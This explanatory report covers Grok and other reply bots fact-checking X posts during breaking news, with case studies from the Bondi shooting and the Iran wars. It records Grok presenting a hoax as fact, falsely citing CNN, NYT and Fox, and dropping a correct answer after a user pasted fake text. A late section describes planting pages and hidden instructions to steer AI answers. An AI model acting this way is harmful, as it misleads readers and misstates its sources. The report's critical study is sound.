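# Chatbots Asked to Fact-Check Posts in Social Media Threads During Breaking News

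## How a chatbot is called into a thread, and what people ask it

A reply bot is a chatbot with its own social media account that posts a public answer when a user tags it in a thread. The best known is Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI that answers on X, formerly Twitter. Users ask it for jokes, translations and opinions on football, but they also routinely ask it to check claims. Someone who doubts a post writes "@grok is this true?" underneath it, and an answer usually appears within a minute or two. A post that asks this is a fact-check request, and the judgment in the answer is a verdict, which may be true, false, mixed or unverified. "Unverified" means that the available evidence does not yet settle the claim either way.

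On 8 March 2026, during the war in Iran, for example, a Turkish-language account shared a video of a burning building and said it showed firefighters in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. Users tagged Grok and asked, "what do you think about it?" Grok replied that firefighters were tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building and linked the scene to reports of missile debris. The video actually showed a fire at Glasgow's Central Station, according to *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* (2026), a report by the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ. Anyone who opened the thread could read Grok's reply until it disappeared from X.

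### From tag to reply

Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The model learns patterns of language rather than storing checked facts, and RTÉ explained that it has no built-in mechanism for testing its output against what is known. Its training also doesn't cover anything that happened after the training ended, so on its own it would be useless for checking claims about a missile strike an hour ago. Software fills this gap through retrieval, which means fetching posts and web pages when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from.

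xAI has made part of this machinery public. In May 2025 it released its system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's message. The company's code page, now under the name SpaceXAI, describes the collection as prompts for the Grok chat assistant and for "the `@grok` bot on X". In September 2026 the page still dated the last change to 18 November 2025, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the published text matches what the bot runs on today. The prompts and the lists of tools that go with them do allow a reasonable reconstruction of what happens after a tag.

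The software first gathers the conversation. A tag such as "is this true?" doesn't identify the claim, so the model needs the post above it and often earlier ones. The training site Jiangren reproduces the tools listed in the prompt for Grok 4, the version xAI introduced in mid-2025. They include tools for fetching a whole thread from X and for viewing images and videos. That prompt is for the chat assistant. The reply bot may have different tools, but its instructions also rely on access to the conversation. In a July 2025 statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), xAI disclosed instructions telling the bot to take in a post's tone, context and language, and to avoid repeating information already in the post.

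The Grok 4 tool list includes two tools for finding posts on X, one by keyword and one by meaning, as well as a web search and a tool that opens a page and summarises it. The model decides whether to use them. The May 2025 prompt for the Grok 3 chat assistant, which Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reposted in Chinese translation, allows the model to search the web and X for real-time information "if needed". If the reply bot works the same way, a reader cannot be sure whether a particular answer rests on a fresh search or only on the model's training.

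The model then writes the answer, guided by its standing instructions. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) reported that the reply bot's prompt included the line "You are extremely skeptical." The @grok account posts the answer as an ordinary reply directly beneath the request, and no editor reads it first.

When Grok replies, it usually does so within minutes. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, measured a median of 2.68 minutes between request and reply in the spring of 2025. For requests from January and February 2026, Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found a median of 59 seconds, with half of all replies arriving between 45 and 75 seconds after the request. The bot had probably become faster, though the comparison is rough because the later sample contains only fact-check requests. Many tags get no answer. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues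 (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, compared hourly counts of posts that mentioned Grok with counts of its replies between August and November 2025 and found that the replies came to about 62% of the mentions.

### Where reply bots came from, and who can use them

Before 2025, a doubtful post on X could receive two kinds of correction. Professional fact-checkers, either journalists or organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes, publish researched verdicts under a stated method. They are generally accurate, but they choose which claims to check and can cover only a small fraction of what circulates. In Community Notes, X's own system, volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. If enough raters with differing rating histories find a note helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post. Both methods depend on human labour and take hours or days, and neither lets a reader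 ask a question and get an answer.

Platforms were meanwhile cutting back on professional fact-checking. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with outside fact-checkers in the United States and adopt a notes system modelled on X's. A few months later, *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), an AFP report published by eNCA on the conflict between India and Pakistan, described users turning to chatbots as technology companies reduced their use of human fact-checkers. It is hard to say whether the cuts caused the turn to chatbots. The habit grew fastest on X, which had no comparable programme to cut and where users could call the bot for free by tagging it.

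xAI had released the first Grok model in November 2023, and for over a year people used it in private chats. On 7 March 2025 it began to answer posts that tagged it. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* (2025) reported few restrictions on the first day, along with a small failure: Grok's own replies promised that users could continue a conversation without tagging it again, and when heise tried this, no answer came. X has a second reply bot, AskPerplexity, from the AI search company Perplexity. The largest count of fact-check requests to the two bots starts in February 2025, before Grok could answer tags, which suggests that AskPerplexity was slightly earlier. Some users play one bot against the other. The Quint, an Indian news site, followed a post comparing the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. One user tagged Grok, whose reply supported the post, and another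 tagged Perplexity, whose reply did too. A third then put the question to Perplexity in different words and got a different answer.

The rules on who may tag Grok have changed repeatedly. Tagging opened to all X users in early August 2025, according to Mei and colleagues, with tighter, undisclosed limits for people who did not pay. On 12 March 2026, two weeks into the Iran war, free users who tagged Grok began to get a message that the feature was only for Premium and Premium+ subscribers. They could still ask questions privately, in the Grok tab or on Grok's website, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). By then the question had become a meme well beyond X, according to Futurism's *Chopping Grok* (2026).

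The ban on free users seems to have softened since. Wack and Warren, writing in October 2026, state that X limits replies to Premium subscribers when demand is high. That is narrower than the March rule, but demand is likely to be highest in the hours after a major event, so free users are most likely to lose the bot when they have most reason to ask. It is also now less clear what a subscriber must pay. The operator's new price list of 12 October, SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), calls its $8 plan Plus and its $30 plan Premium, whereas $8 a month used to buy Premium. The list includes daily access to Grok for free accounts but has no entry for replies in threads.

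Other large platforms have mostly kept their assistants private. On Instagram, for example, Meta AI answers in a chat that only the user sees. In May 2026 Meta began testing a public version on Threads, its rival to X, where users can tag an account called @meta.ai and get a reply in the conversation. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* (2026) described it as an early beta for Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore. As of December 2026, X is still where the practice is established, and nearly all the research concerns Grok.

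### How many people ask

The fullest count comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), an attempt to collect every English-language fact-check request to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The paper's February 2026 version has 1,671,841 requests, while Wack and Warren cite 1,555,275 from the September 2026 version. The news site Indicator reported almost 1.4 million from the same project. About 1.6 million is a fair round figure. Indicator also reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message sent to Grok in its first six months in threads, with 447,083 posts.

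Demand had not faded by early 2026. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok and contained one of a few stock phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The sample held 47,899 requests from January and February, which scales up to roughly 8,000 a day. The count by Renault and colleagues works out to between 6,000 and 7,000 a day, though it covers two bots and a wider range of wordings.

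Fact-check requests are a small share of the posts that call on Grok. In the last seven days of August 2025, Mei and colleagues recorded more than 7.1 million posts that called on it for any purpose. That week was unusual because a marketing video from the Grok account had just drawn over 78 million views. Over the full three months they studied, the average was about 557,000 posts a day.

Mentions of Grok rose when the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. RTÉ exported data from a social media monitoring tool and found 1.8 million mentions that day, up about 40% from a daily average of 1.27 million. That average is more than double the figure from the previous autumn, but the two figures come from different tools, and the gap may owe as much to counting as to growth. The 40% increase covers all mentions of Grok, not just requests for fact-checks, and X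 as a whole was unusually busy that weekend. Its head of product announced a record day for usage on 1 March and another on 2 March. Many of the posts did ask Grok to supply or check claims about the war. On 5 March Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged more of them, urging users to "fact check and ask questions about any post".

### What they ask

Bobek and colleagues give the most detailed picture of the early months. They searched X minute by minute for posts by the Grok account between 7 March and 28 May 2025, then traced each reply back to the request that prompted it and to the post under discussion. This produced 169,137 pairs of request and reply in all languages. They used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to assign each request one of nine purposes, based on the pair, one earlier post and any pictures. To check the model, two research assistants labelled 500 pairs by hand. The assistants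 agreed with each other well but far from perfectly, and the model's balanced accuracy against their labels averaged 0.767, so the percentages are approximate.

Requests for information were the largest group, at 36.6%, such as asking who is in a picture or where a surname comes from. Verification requests, such as "is this true?" or "is this real?", came second at 17.8%, followed by debate at 12.5% and humour at 9.9%. Four in five requests were replies to an existing post, so people mostly use the bot to react to what they are reading. Just under half of the requests were in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic, so results based only on English posts leave out more than half of requests.

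Renault and colleagues found that only 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity were fact-checking requests, less than half the share that Bobek's team found. Renault's study covers English requests to both bots over eight months, while Bobek's covers Grok alone, in every language, during its first twelve weeks in threads. The difference in how the studies identified fact-checking requests probably matters more. Indicator's description suggests that the lower figure comes from counting explicit requests for verification. A model that processes the whole exchange can also detect requests that are clear only from context, such as a bare "@grok?" under a dubious video. Nobody has run both methods on the same posts, so how much each difference contributes is a guess.

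A third figure shows how much the labelling rule alone can change the result. Mei and colleagues sampled 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025 and allowed each one several labels. Fact-checking came to 21.7% and information-seeking to 51%, and 16% of the information-seeking posts, or about 8% of the whole sample, also counted as fact-checking. If each post had been given only one label and every overlapping post had been classed as information-seeking, fact-checking would have dropped to between 13% and 14%. The 17.8% that Bobek's team found under a one-label rule falls between that and 21.7%. The evidence can't narrow the share much further than between a thirteenth and a fifth of requests, depending on what counts as fact-checking.

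Most people seem to try the bot and then stop using it. In the spring 2025 data, which are a sample of Grok's replies, 76.8% of users appeared once and only 1.46% made five or more requests. Bobek and colleagues read this as wide but shallow adoption. The true share of one-time users must be lower, because someone who asked ten times could easily appear in the sample once. Users who appeared once asked for verification more often than repeat users did (20.2% of requests versus 15%), while repeat users were much more likely to debate.

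Some people tag a chatbot without wanting an answer, for example to mock the person who posted. Mei and colleagues sorted interactions by Grok's role in the conversation. In 19.4% of cases it was an advocate, called in to support one side of an argument, and in 11.2% it was a "truth arbiter", asked to settle a disputed matter. Wack and Warren used a language model to judge whether the requests in their sample were sincere, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues found that people who requested fact-checks from Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true for Perplexity.

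What people ask chatbots to check depends heavily on which threads are sampled. In Wack and Warren's sample, 89.8% of the answered requests concerned whether a stated fact was true, 5% whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6% whether somebody had really said the words attributed to them. The 5% is probably too low, because their search phrases did not include "is this real", the natural question to ask about a picture. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* (2025) examined a single thread about a breaking event, looking at the 434 replies that tagged Grok under a post by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about the Los Angeles protests of June 2025. The largest group, nearly 68%, included requests to confirm that the photographs were authentic.

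In the spring 2025 data, the median verification request came about six hours after the post it questioned, the longest median delay for any type of request. Half came sooner, in many cases while reporters were still working out what had happened.

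## Gathering evidence while the event is still unfolding

A chatbot can only retrieve what somebody has already published, which is very little in the first minutes after a shooting or a missile strike. A few people at the scene post what they see, one or two upload a clip, and far more people elsewhere start guessing. News reports follow over the next few hours, and most fact-checks arrive the next day. A reply bot asked the same question at 7 pm, at midnight and at noon the next day may use quite different evidence each time.

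The shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney shows how long reliable information can take to appear. At about 6.40 pm on Sunday 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration and killed 15 people. About five minutes later, a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. Footage of the struggle was circulating on X about an hour after that, according to Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*, but the television network 7News did not identify him until roughly 11 pm. For most of the evening, a search for the rescuer would have found many copies of the video but little reliable information about his name.

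### Ten posts, one witness

Most of what a search finds in that gap is copied. Few people see an attack, and those who do are trying to escape, while anyone with a phone can repeat a claim in a second. One X post that gave the Bondi rescuer a false name had more than 2,000 reposts, according to *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*, a check by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. News sites also copy, so ten headlines may all rest on one agency report, which may itself rest on one phone call.

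Suppose a post says that a missile has hit a certain hospital, and the odds that this is true are 1 to 100 before any witness reports. A witness then reports seeing the strike. If such a report is twice as likely to appear when the hospital has been hit as when it hasn't, it doubles the odds. Ten independent witnesses of the same quality multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising them to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

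If instead one witness posts and nine people copy the post, the odds only double, to 2 to 100, or a probability of about 2%. The copies add no evidence because they would have appeared whether or not the witness was right. Software that mistook twenty reposts for twenty witnesses would multiply the odds by more than a million.

Witness reports are independent, in the sense used here, if one report doesn't change the chance of the next, whether we assume the hospital was hit or assume it wasn't. Reports from two neighbours watching from separate windows are nearly independent, but reports from two people who read the same rumour are not, even if they word it differently. Many real cases fall somewhere in between. If each independent report doubles the odds, ten posts that trace back to three separate witnesses multiply the odds by eight. A copy can also add some evidence, for example when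 a newsroom works out where a clip was filmed before running it.

Search results show a model the posts, but usually not where each author got the claim. Identical phrases, timestamps and a shared link can point to a common origin. Tracing that origin takes extra searches, but the bot typically answers in about a minute.

### The rescuer who did not exist

At 9.46 pm on the night of the Bondi attack, more than an hour before 7News had the rescuer's name, somebody posted on X an article from a website called The Daily. It falsely identified the man who had disarmed an attacker as Edward Crabtree, a 43-year-old IT professional, and carried an "exclusive interview" from his hospital bed. The site's address imitated that of The Daily Aus, a real Australian news outlet.

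The article was a poor forgery. Schenk (2025) found in *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter* that someone had registered the domain anonymously on the day of the attack, and that the pictures beside the related stories changed at random whenever the page reloaded. Atkinson (2025) pointed out in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* that the article put the attack at 2.47 pm on Saturday, more than a day too early. It also described Crabtree pinning the gunman to the ground, but the video shows the gunman walking away. Anyone who compared the article with the footage could have rejected it without knowing the rescuer's real name.

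Grok repeated the story about Crabtree anyway. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) traced Grok's first reply about him to 12.25 am on Monday, when the correct name had been public for well over an hour. The reply presented the story as fact, and Grok gave several other users the same answer over the next hour or so. The shortage of evidence earlier in the evening can't explain the error, because Grok answered from bad evidence when good evidence was available.

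Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found a likely reason for Grok's error in one of the early threads. Two users had taken offence at a viral post that celebrated al Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One told Grok to state the hero's real name, and it correctly answered Ahmed. The other then pasted in the text of the fake article, and Grok switched to Crabtree. Its reply included a death toll of four and a visit from the prime minister. Because the bot also reads the thread, users can give it evidence directly, and here text from a stranger led it to abandon a correct answer.

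The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Startup Daily describes a user who replied to a post about al Ahmed by insisting that the man was an IT professional called Edward Crabtree, then tagged Grok under that reply and asked who Edward Crabtree was. A search for an invented name mostly finds pages that use it, and that night many of those pages must have been the hoax and its copies. Searching for the name later was much safer. When Schenk searched Google News for it together with "Bondi", the results were fact-checks, stories about al Ahmed and a report by The Verge on Grok's mistake.

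Grok's answers improved unevenly. After the first run of errors, some replies offered both names. Others described the Crabtree story as AI-generated fake news from a newly created website. That was probably right, since two AI-text detectors had also classed the article as likely machine-written, though such tools are fallible. At 4 am, hours after the first correct explanation, Grok was still telling some users that Crabtree was the hero. Information Age even found the name in a reply to someone who had asked about creating a children's book.

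Grok also misidentified genuine pictures of the attack. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* quotes a reply in which Grok described the video of al Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park. It added, "Searches across sources show no verified location, date, or injuries." Grok may well have reported its searches accurately, but when a clip is only hours old, a search is likely to find nothing whether the clip is real or not, so an empty result is hardly evidence either way.

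An AFP report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists other mistakes. Grok misidentified a photograph of al Ahmed as one of an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, citing CNN and other media. It attributed another scene from the attack to Cyclone Alfred, a storm from earlier that year, and corrected itself only after a user pressed it to reconsider. It also labelled an authentic photograph of a bloodied survivor "staged" or "fake". When AFP asked xAI about the errors, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies."

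Users soon shared the reply about the survivor as proof that he was an actor, and a conspiracy article then cited it, according to AAP FactCheck's *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*. In a later search, that article could look like independent confirmation, even though it relied on the reply.

These replies are better evidence of how the errors arose than of how common they were, because journalists collected them for being wrong and nobody has published a count of how often Grok named the rescuer correctly that night. Startup Daily's reporter doubted that the false answers spread very far, and thought most people who tagged Grok wanted support for what they already believed.

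### Accurate reports and a false video

During the war between Israel and Iran, six months before Bondi, Grok reached wrong verdicts from true reports, whereas at Bondi the retrieved or pasted text was false. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. One case is an AI-made video of buildings collapsing, supposedly after an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. When users asked whether it was real, Grok answered several times that it appeared to be, based on current reporting by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN.

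The outlets' accurate reporting on the war made it very likely that missiles had hit Israel, but the users had asked about a particular video, and the stories contained almost nothing about it. Reports of a strike on a city are about equally likely to exist whether a given clip of the damage is genuine or fake, so they should barely change the odds that the clip is genuine. They may even justify more caution, since a real strike gives people a reason to fabricate footage of it.

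A system could avoid this error by checking separately whether a strike took place and whether this video shows it. For the video, useful evidence would be an earlier copy, a report from a news organisation that had traced the footage, or a match between the buildings and a real street. Matching the buildings requires image checking rather than text search.

A reply that mentions respected outlets may also attribute to them something they never reported. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, a rumour named a Utah Democrat as the suspect. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it confirmed the name, citing "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of the three had named the man, according to a NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database. He was a 77-year-old retired banker who said he had been in Toronto at the time. Few readers would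 have caught this error without opening three news sites, and Startup Daily noted that Grok's replies on Bondi never linked to a source.

### Which sources to use, and whether to wait

Designers of reply bots must decide how much weight to give social media posts relative to news sites. Posts are faster. The Bondi footage was on X about three hours before a broadcaster identified the man in it, and a bot that ignored posts would have missed the best evidence of the evening. News organisations are slower because they check the material, and they have a reputation to lose if it is wrong.

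Major news sites can also be harder for AI companies to reach. Among the top 100 news sites in the United States and Britain, 81% of the American sites and 77% of the British ones block bots that collect training data, according to Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites*. The effect on live answers is uncertain, because a publisher can block training bots but still admit those that fetch pages for a search, and because some AI companies ignore or work around the blocks. Misinformation sites are less likely to block bots. One expert quoted by Fast Company Middle East cautioned against assuming that this makes answers less reliable, since developers filter and weigh sources both in training and when a model responds. Grok, meanwhile, can always access posts on X, and the operator's instructions on which media to trust can further skew its choice of sources.

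Recency and reliability also conflict. Casualty figures and names change by the hour, so a system that favours established pages may repeat an outdated number, but one that favours new pages will accept a site registered that afternoon. A domain's age would have been an easily checked warning sign in the Bondi case, although it doesn't help against a false claim on an old site.

Accurate reports of older events can also mislead. During the Israel-Iran war, DFRLab found replies that attributed an AI-made video of a ruined Tel Aviv airport to a real missile attack there in early May, nearly six weeks before. Senior officials can also be wrong in the first hours. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, initially told journalists that a Jewish bystander had disarmed the Bondi gunman, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

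A chatbot could also wait before answering. Answering immediately may reach the person before they share the post, and even a report of what is still missing could slow a rumour. But the evidence usually gets better, sometimes within hours. A trial by Full Fact gives some idea of how much better. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models neutral questions about false claims just before publishing a fact-check, then asked again afterwards.

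In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors, some shared by several models. Of these, 33 occurred before a fact check was published and six afterwards. Grok, for instance, first accepted an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances as real, then later rejected it, citing the published check. But it continued to describe a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. In another case it stopped accepting a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

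The fall from 33 to six suggests that published checks help a good deal. Neither figure gives an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many claims it asked about in total. Its staff used developer connections rather than the public apps or the reply bot on X. OpenAI objected to this and to questions that contained links to posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date. These objections matter for estimating how often the ordinary products fail, but less for comparing answers before and after publication, because the method stayed the same.

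### What happens when the fact-check exists

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test of how much good sources help. The researchers gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. Each model had to reproduce PolitiFact's label on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or choose "Not Enough Information". Some models worked from memory, some had extra reasoning, and some could search the web. The researchers then tested every model again, this time providing relevant PolitiFact summaries.

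They scored the results by macro F1, on which a perfect score is 1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that agree with PolitiFact, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses of it that the model matched. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

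The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone. Reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini by 0.35, but Google's models did worse with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page when they had it. The overall gain from search was moderate mainly because the two companies' results differed so much.

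The PolitiFact summaries helped almost everywhere and raised macro F1 by an average of 233%. This is a relative gain, so a score that rises by 233% ends up at 3.33 times its starting value. In the best result, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a model's score rose by 0.63, from 0.27 to 0.90, on a scale that ends at 1. Relative gains also look largest where the starting score is lowest. GPT-4o with web search, which was already strong, gained only 0.16, or about 21%.

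The researchers conclude that models fail mostly because they lack the right information, rather than because they reason poorly. Their experiment supports this, but under conditions that favored the models. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries that the software fetched as closest to a claim included the matching one 98% of the time, so the models nearly always had the answer in the text they were given. Web search also helped in this way to some extent, as GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

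No such article exists for a claim that is an hour old. DeVerna and colleagues say that they did not test breaking news and that performance there may be worse. They also tested no Grok model, and the models they used, from 2024 and early 2025, are several generations behind those of late 2026. Their result applies best to old claims that resurface and to the later days of a crisis, when fact-checkers have covered the first hoaxes but people are still sharing them.

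During the 2026 war in Iran, the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh published 92 checks and investigations between the first strikes on 28 February and the ceasefire on 8 April. For *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, counted mentions of the service in Grok's replies. It found three on 27 February, 147 the next day and 214 on 1 March. By 8 April the total had reached 560, in 17 languages.

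Many of these replies concerned a missile strike that killed 160 children and five staff at a girls' school in the city of Minab. Some posts claimed that the pictures came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh began checking them within hours and traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. Retrieval worked as it should in this case, making Factnameh's research available in languages in which it doesn't publish.

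The numbers are small compared with the 1.8 million mentions of Grok that RTÉ counted on 28 February alone. ASL19's count also measures only how often replies named the service, not whether they used its work correctly. But nearly two thirds of those mentions fell on the first two days of the war, so a specialist newsroom can evidently reach a reply bot's answers very early if it publishes in time.

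ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they block AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI companies), and another 22.6% did not know whether they do. Publishers may have good reasons to block crawlers, such as cost or copyright, but if they block one that a search service relies on, the service may be unable to fetch their article when somebody asks about the claim. ASL19 recommends that fact-checkers check their crawler settings and use ClaimReview, a standard set of labels that lets software identify a fact-check's claim and verdict.

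### Evidence planted to steer the answer

If a reply bot answers from whatever it finds, people who want a particular answer have a reason to supply the evidence, for example by publishing a page for the bot to find. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a reporter who wrote an entirely invented article about technology journalists and competitive hot-dog eating on a personal website. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. They probably found the article through live retrieval rather than training, despite Schneier's title, because companies don't retrain their main models overnight.

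The subject was well chosen because nobody else had written about it, so the false page had no competition. Breaking news creates the same conditions for a few hours. It is not known whether The Daily's author had Grok in mind, because a privacy service in Iceland hides the registrant's details and the article would have fooled many human readers even without a chatbot.

Bait posts try to mislead a chatbot through the question they ask it. Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (September 2026) described a series of X posts that looked like screenshots of New York Post stories and tagged Grok in the caption. The account called itself parody, but many of the images were not labeled as parody. One fake headline reported that a Jewish teacher had been slashed in the name of ISIS. The caption said the teacher had been caught faking the attack and demanded a yes-or-no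 answer from Grok. The photograph came from a 2016 article about kidney donation.

Neither answer would be right, because "yes" endorses the accusation and "no" can suggest that the attack in the headline really happened. A sound reply has to reject the premise, so the bot must check whether the newspaper ran the story, as Lead Stories did when it searched the Post's website for another of the headlines. Other posts in the series asked Grok to begin with a person's religious background, so that the bot would supply the detail the poster wanted to highlight. These fakes, or at least similar ones, were already confusing people outside the account's own audience. Four days earlier, Lead Stories' *New York Post Did NOT Publish Article About Jewish Student's Dorm Door* (2026) had debunked another invented headline about an antisemitic attack.

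Text can also carry instructions aimed at the model. A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one sequence of text, and it can't always reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Someone can exploit this by placing a command in a post or web page, sometimes where a human reader won't notice it. ASL19 warns that people are already planting both content and instructions to push AI answers towards particular sources. Developers can label outside text as untrusted and train models to ignore instructions inside it, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The user who pasted the Crabtree article into a thread influenced Grok's answer without a hidden command, because Grok treated the pasted text as evidence.

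## Checking photographs and video

News reports can confirm that missiles hit a city, but not that a particular clip shows the damage. To establish that, someone has to examine the clip itself. Journalists and open-source investigators, who reconstruct events from material anyone can find online, have a fairly settled method for this. Their method has little in common with what seems to happen when a user tags Grok.

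### How a person checks a picture

A verifier usually starts by looking for the earliest copy. In a reverse image search, the user submits a picture instead of words, and the search engine returns pages with the same picture or similar ones. For a video, the verifier submits several still frames. A copy from before the event is conclusive, since a clip that was online in 2021 can't show a strike in 2026. Finding no older copy proves less, because search engines miss many copies, but anyone who still insists that the picture is old should be able to produce the original.

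The next step is to find where the footage was filmed, which investigators call geolocation. Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a video supposedly showed women in niqabs walking past a brick wall in London. A reverse image search led to a TikTok post that gave the location as an Islamic boarding school in Temboro, on the Indonesian island of Java. That post could also have been wrong, so Full Fact's staff compared the wall, an angled entrance, a line of trees and a building with green lintels against satellite images of Temboro until they found the street. The work took hours, including a final check on Google Street View that confirmed the location.

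A verifier can use shadows to work out what time of day an image was taken. If an upright object of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, the sun's angle a above the horizon is given by tan a = h ÷ s. Only the ratio matters, so the verifier can measure both lengths on a screen. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) tests the method on a photograph from Jerusalem, with an object 2.33 units high and a shadow of 3.53. The ratio is 0.66, which puts the sun about 33 degrees up. For that place and date, a sun calculator gave 9.37 am, and the camera recorded 9.43. The method works only if the verifier already knows the place and date, the ground is flat, and the object and its shadow lie roughly at right angles to the camera. Each shadow length also occurs twice a day, so the verifier has to use the shadow's direction to tell morning from afternoon. Weather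 is a cruder check, but snow or bare trees can rule out a place or a month in seconds.

The verifier also checks who uploaded the picture. A named agency photographer is a better source than an account that posts war clips from everywhere. In the first days of the 2026 Iran war, X's head of product said the company had found a man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-made war videos, RTÉ reported. The accounts' names had changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar.

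A camera normally writes the time, and sometimes the location, into the image file. Social media sites usually strip this data out, according to Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder*, a guide to one of its tools, so the verifier has to ask for the original file or consult a photo agency's archive. Finally, the verifier can look for signs that software generated the picture. DW's *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) examined a clip of a missile hitting a building in Tel Aviv in which the rooftop antennas collapse before the missile arrives. Such errors help the verifier, but they become rarer as the generators improve.

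### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A video soon appeared showing a crowd outside a smoking, partly collapsed building. Several people applied the procedure to this footage and described their work, so readers can follow it almost step by step.

New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) is a first-person account by a journalist who began checking the video that day. The journalist ran screenshots through Google, Bing and Yandex and found no copy from before 28 February. A source said the school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) on Resalat Boulevard. The journalist followed that road on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for about half an hour and identified a likely site from some large trees and the outline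 of the building. Meanwhile, someone on Telegram had posted a match that also used the pattern of the kerb. Two other investigators, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, arrived at the same coordinates.

The Telegram post helped the journalist, so not all of these matches were fully independent. That matters less here than with witness reports, because anyone can repeat the comparison. Human Rights Watch (2026) also verified a video that shows the lines of a soccer pitch, a volleyball net and brightly painted walls. Satellite images show the pitch marked out in the school's courtyard by August 2017.

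Satellite images also narrow down the time of the strike. They show the school intact at 10.23 am, and the first video of the attack that Human Rights Watch found online was posted 84 minutes later, at 11.47. Iranian officials put the strike at about 10.45. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* later concluded from the sun's position in the footage that the school was probably hit in the first of two waves of strikes.

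Caution about the uploaders was justified. Internet traffic in Iran fell by 98% that day, and much of the material came through state media, which had an interest in blaming the United States and Israel. But even if a biased source's caption was wrong, the trees and the kerb shown could still be accurate. The amount of local detail also made AI generation unlikely. When NPR (2026) checked another video from the same compound, it noted that AI-made videos of the war typically lacked location-specific details unless they showed a well-known place, such as a major landmark.

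The same checks discredited a rival claim that a misfired Iranian rocket had hit the school. The picture offered as proof showed snowcapped mountains, which are not visible from Minab. It came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away.

None of this established who fired the missile or how many people died. New Lines Magazine's journalist reached no conclusion about who fired it because there were no weapon fragments to examine. Bellingcat cites later press reports of a preliminary US military finding that an American strike probably hit the school. Iranian authorities gave a death toll of 168, which Amnesty International could not confirm in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). In June, Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) put the toll at more than 150, including 120 children, fewer children than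 some earlier accounts gave.

### What Grok made of the same video

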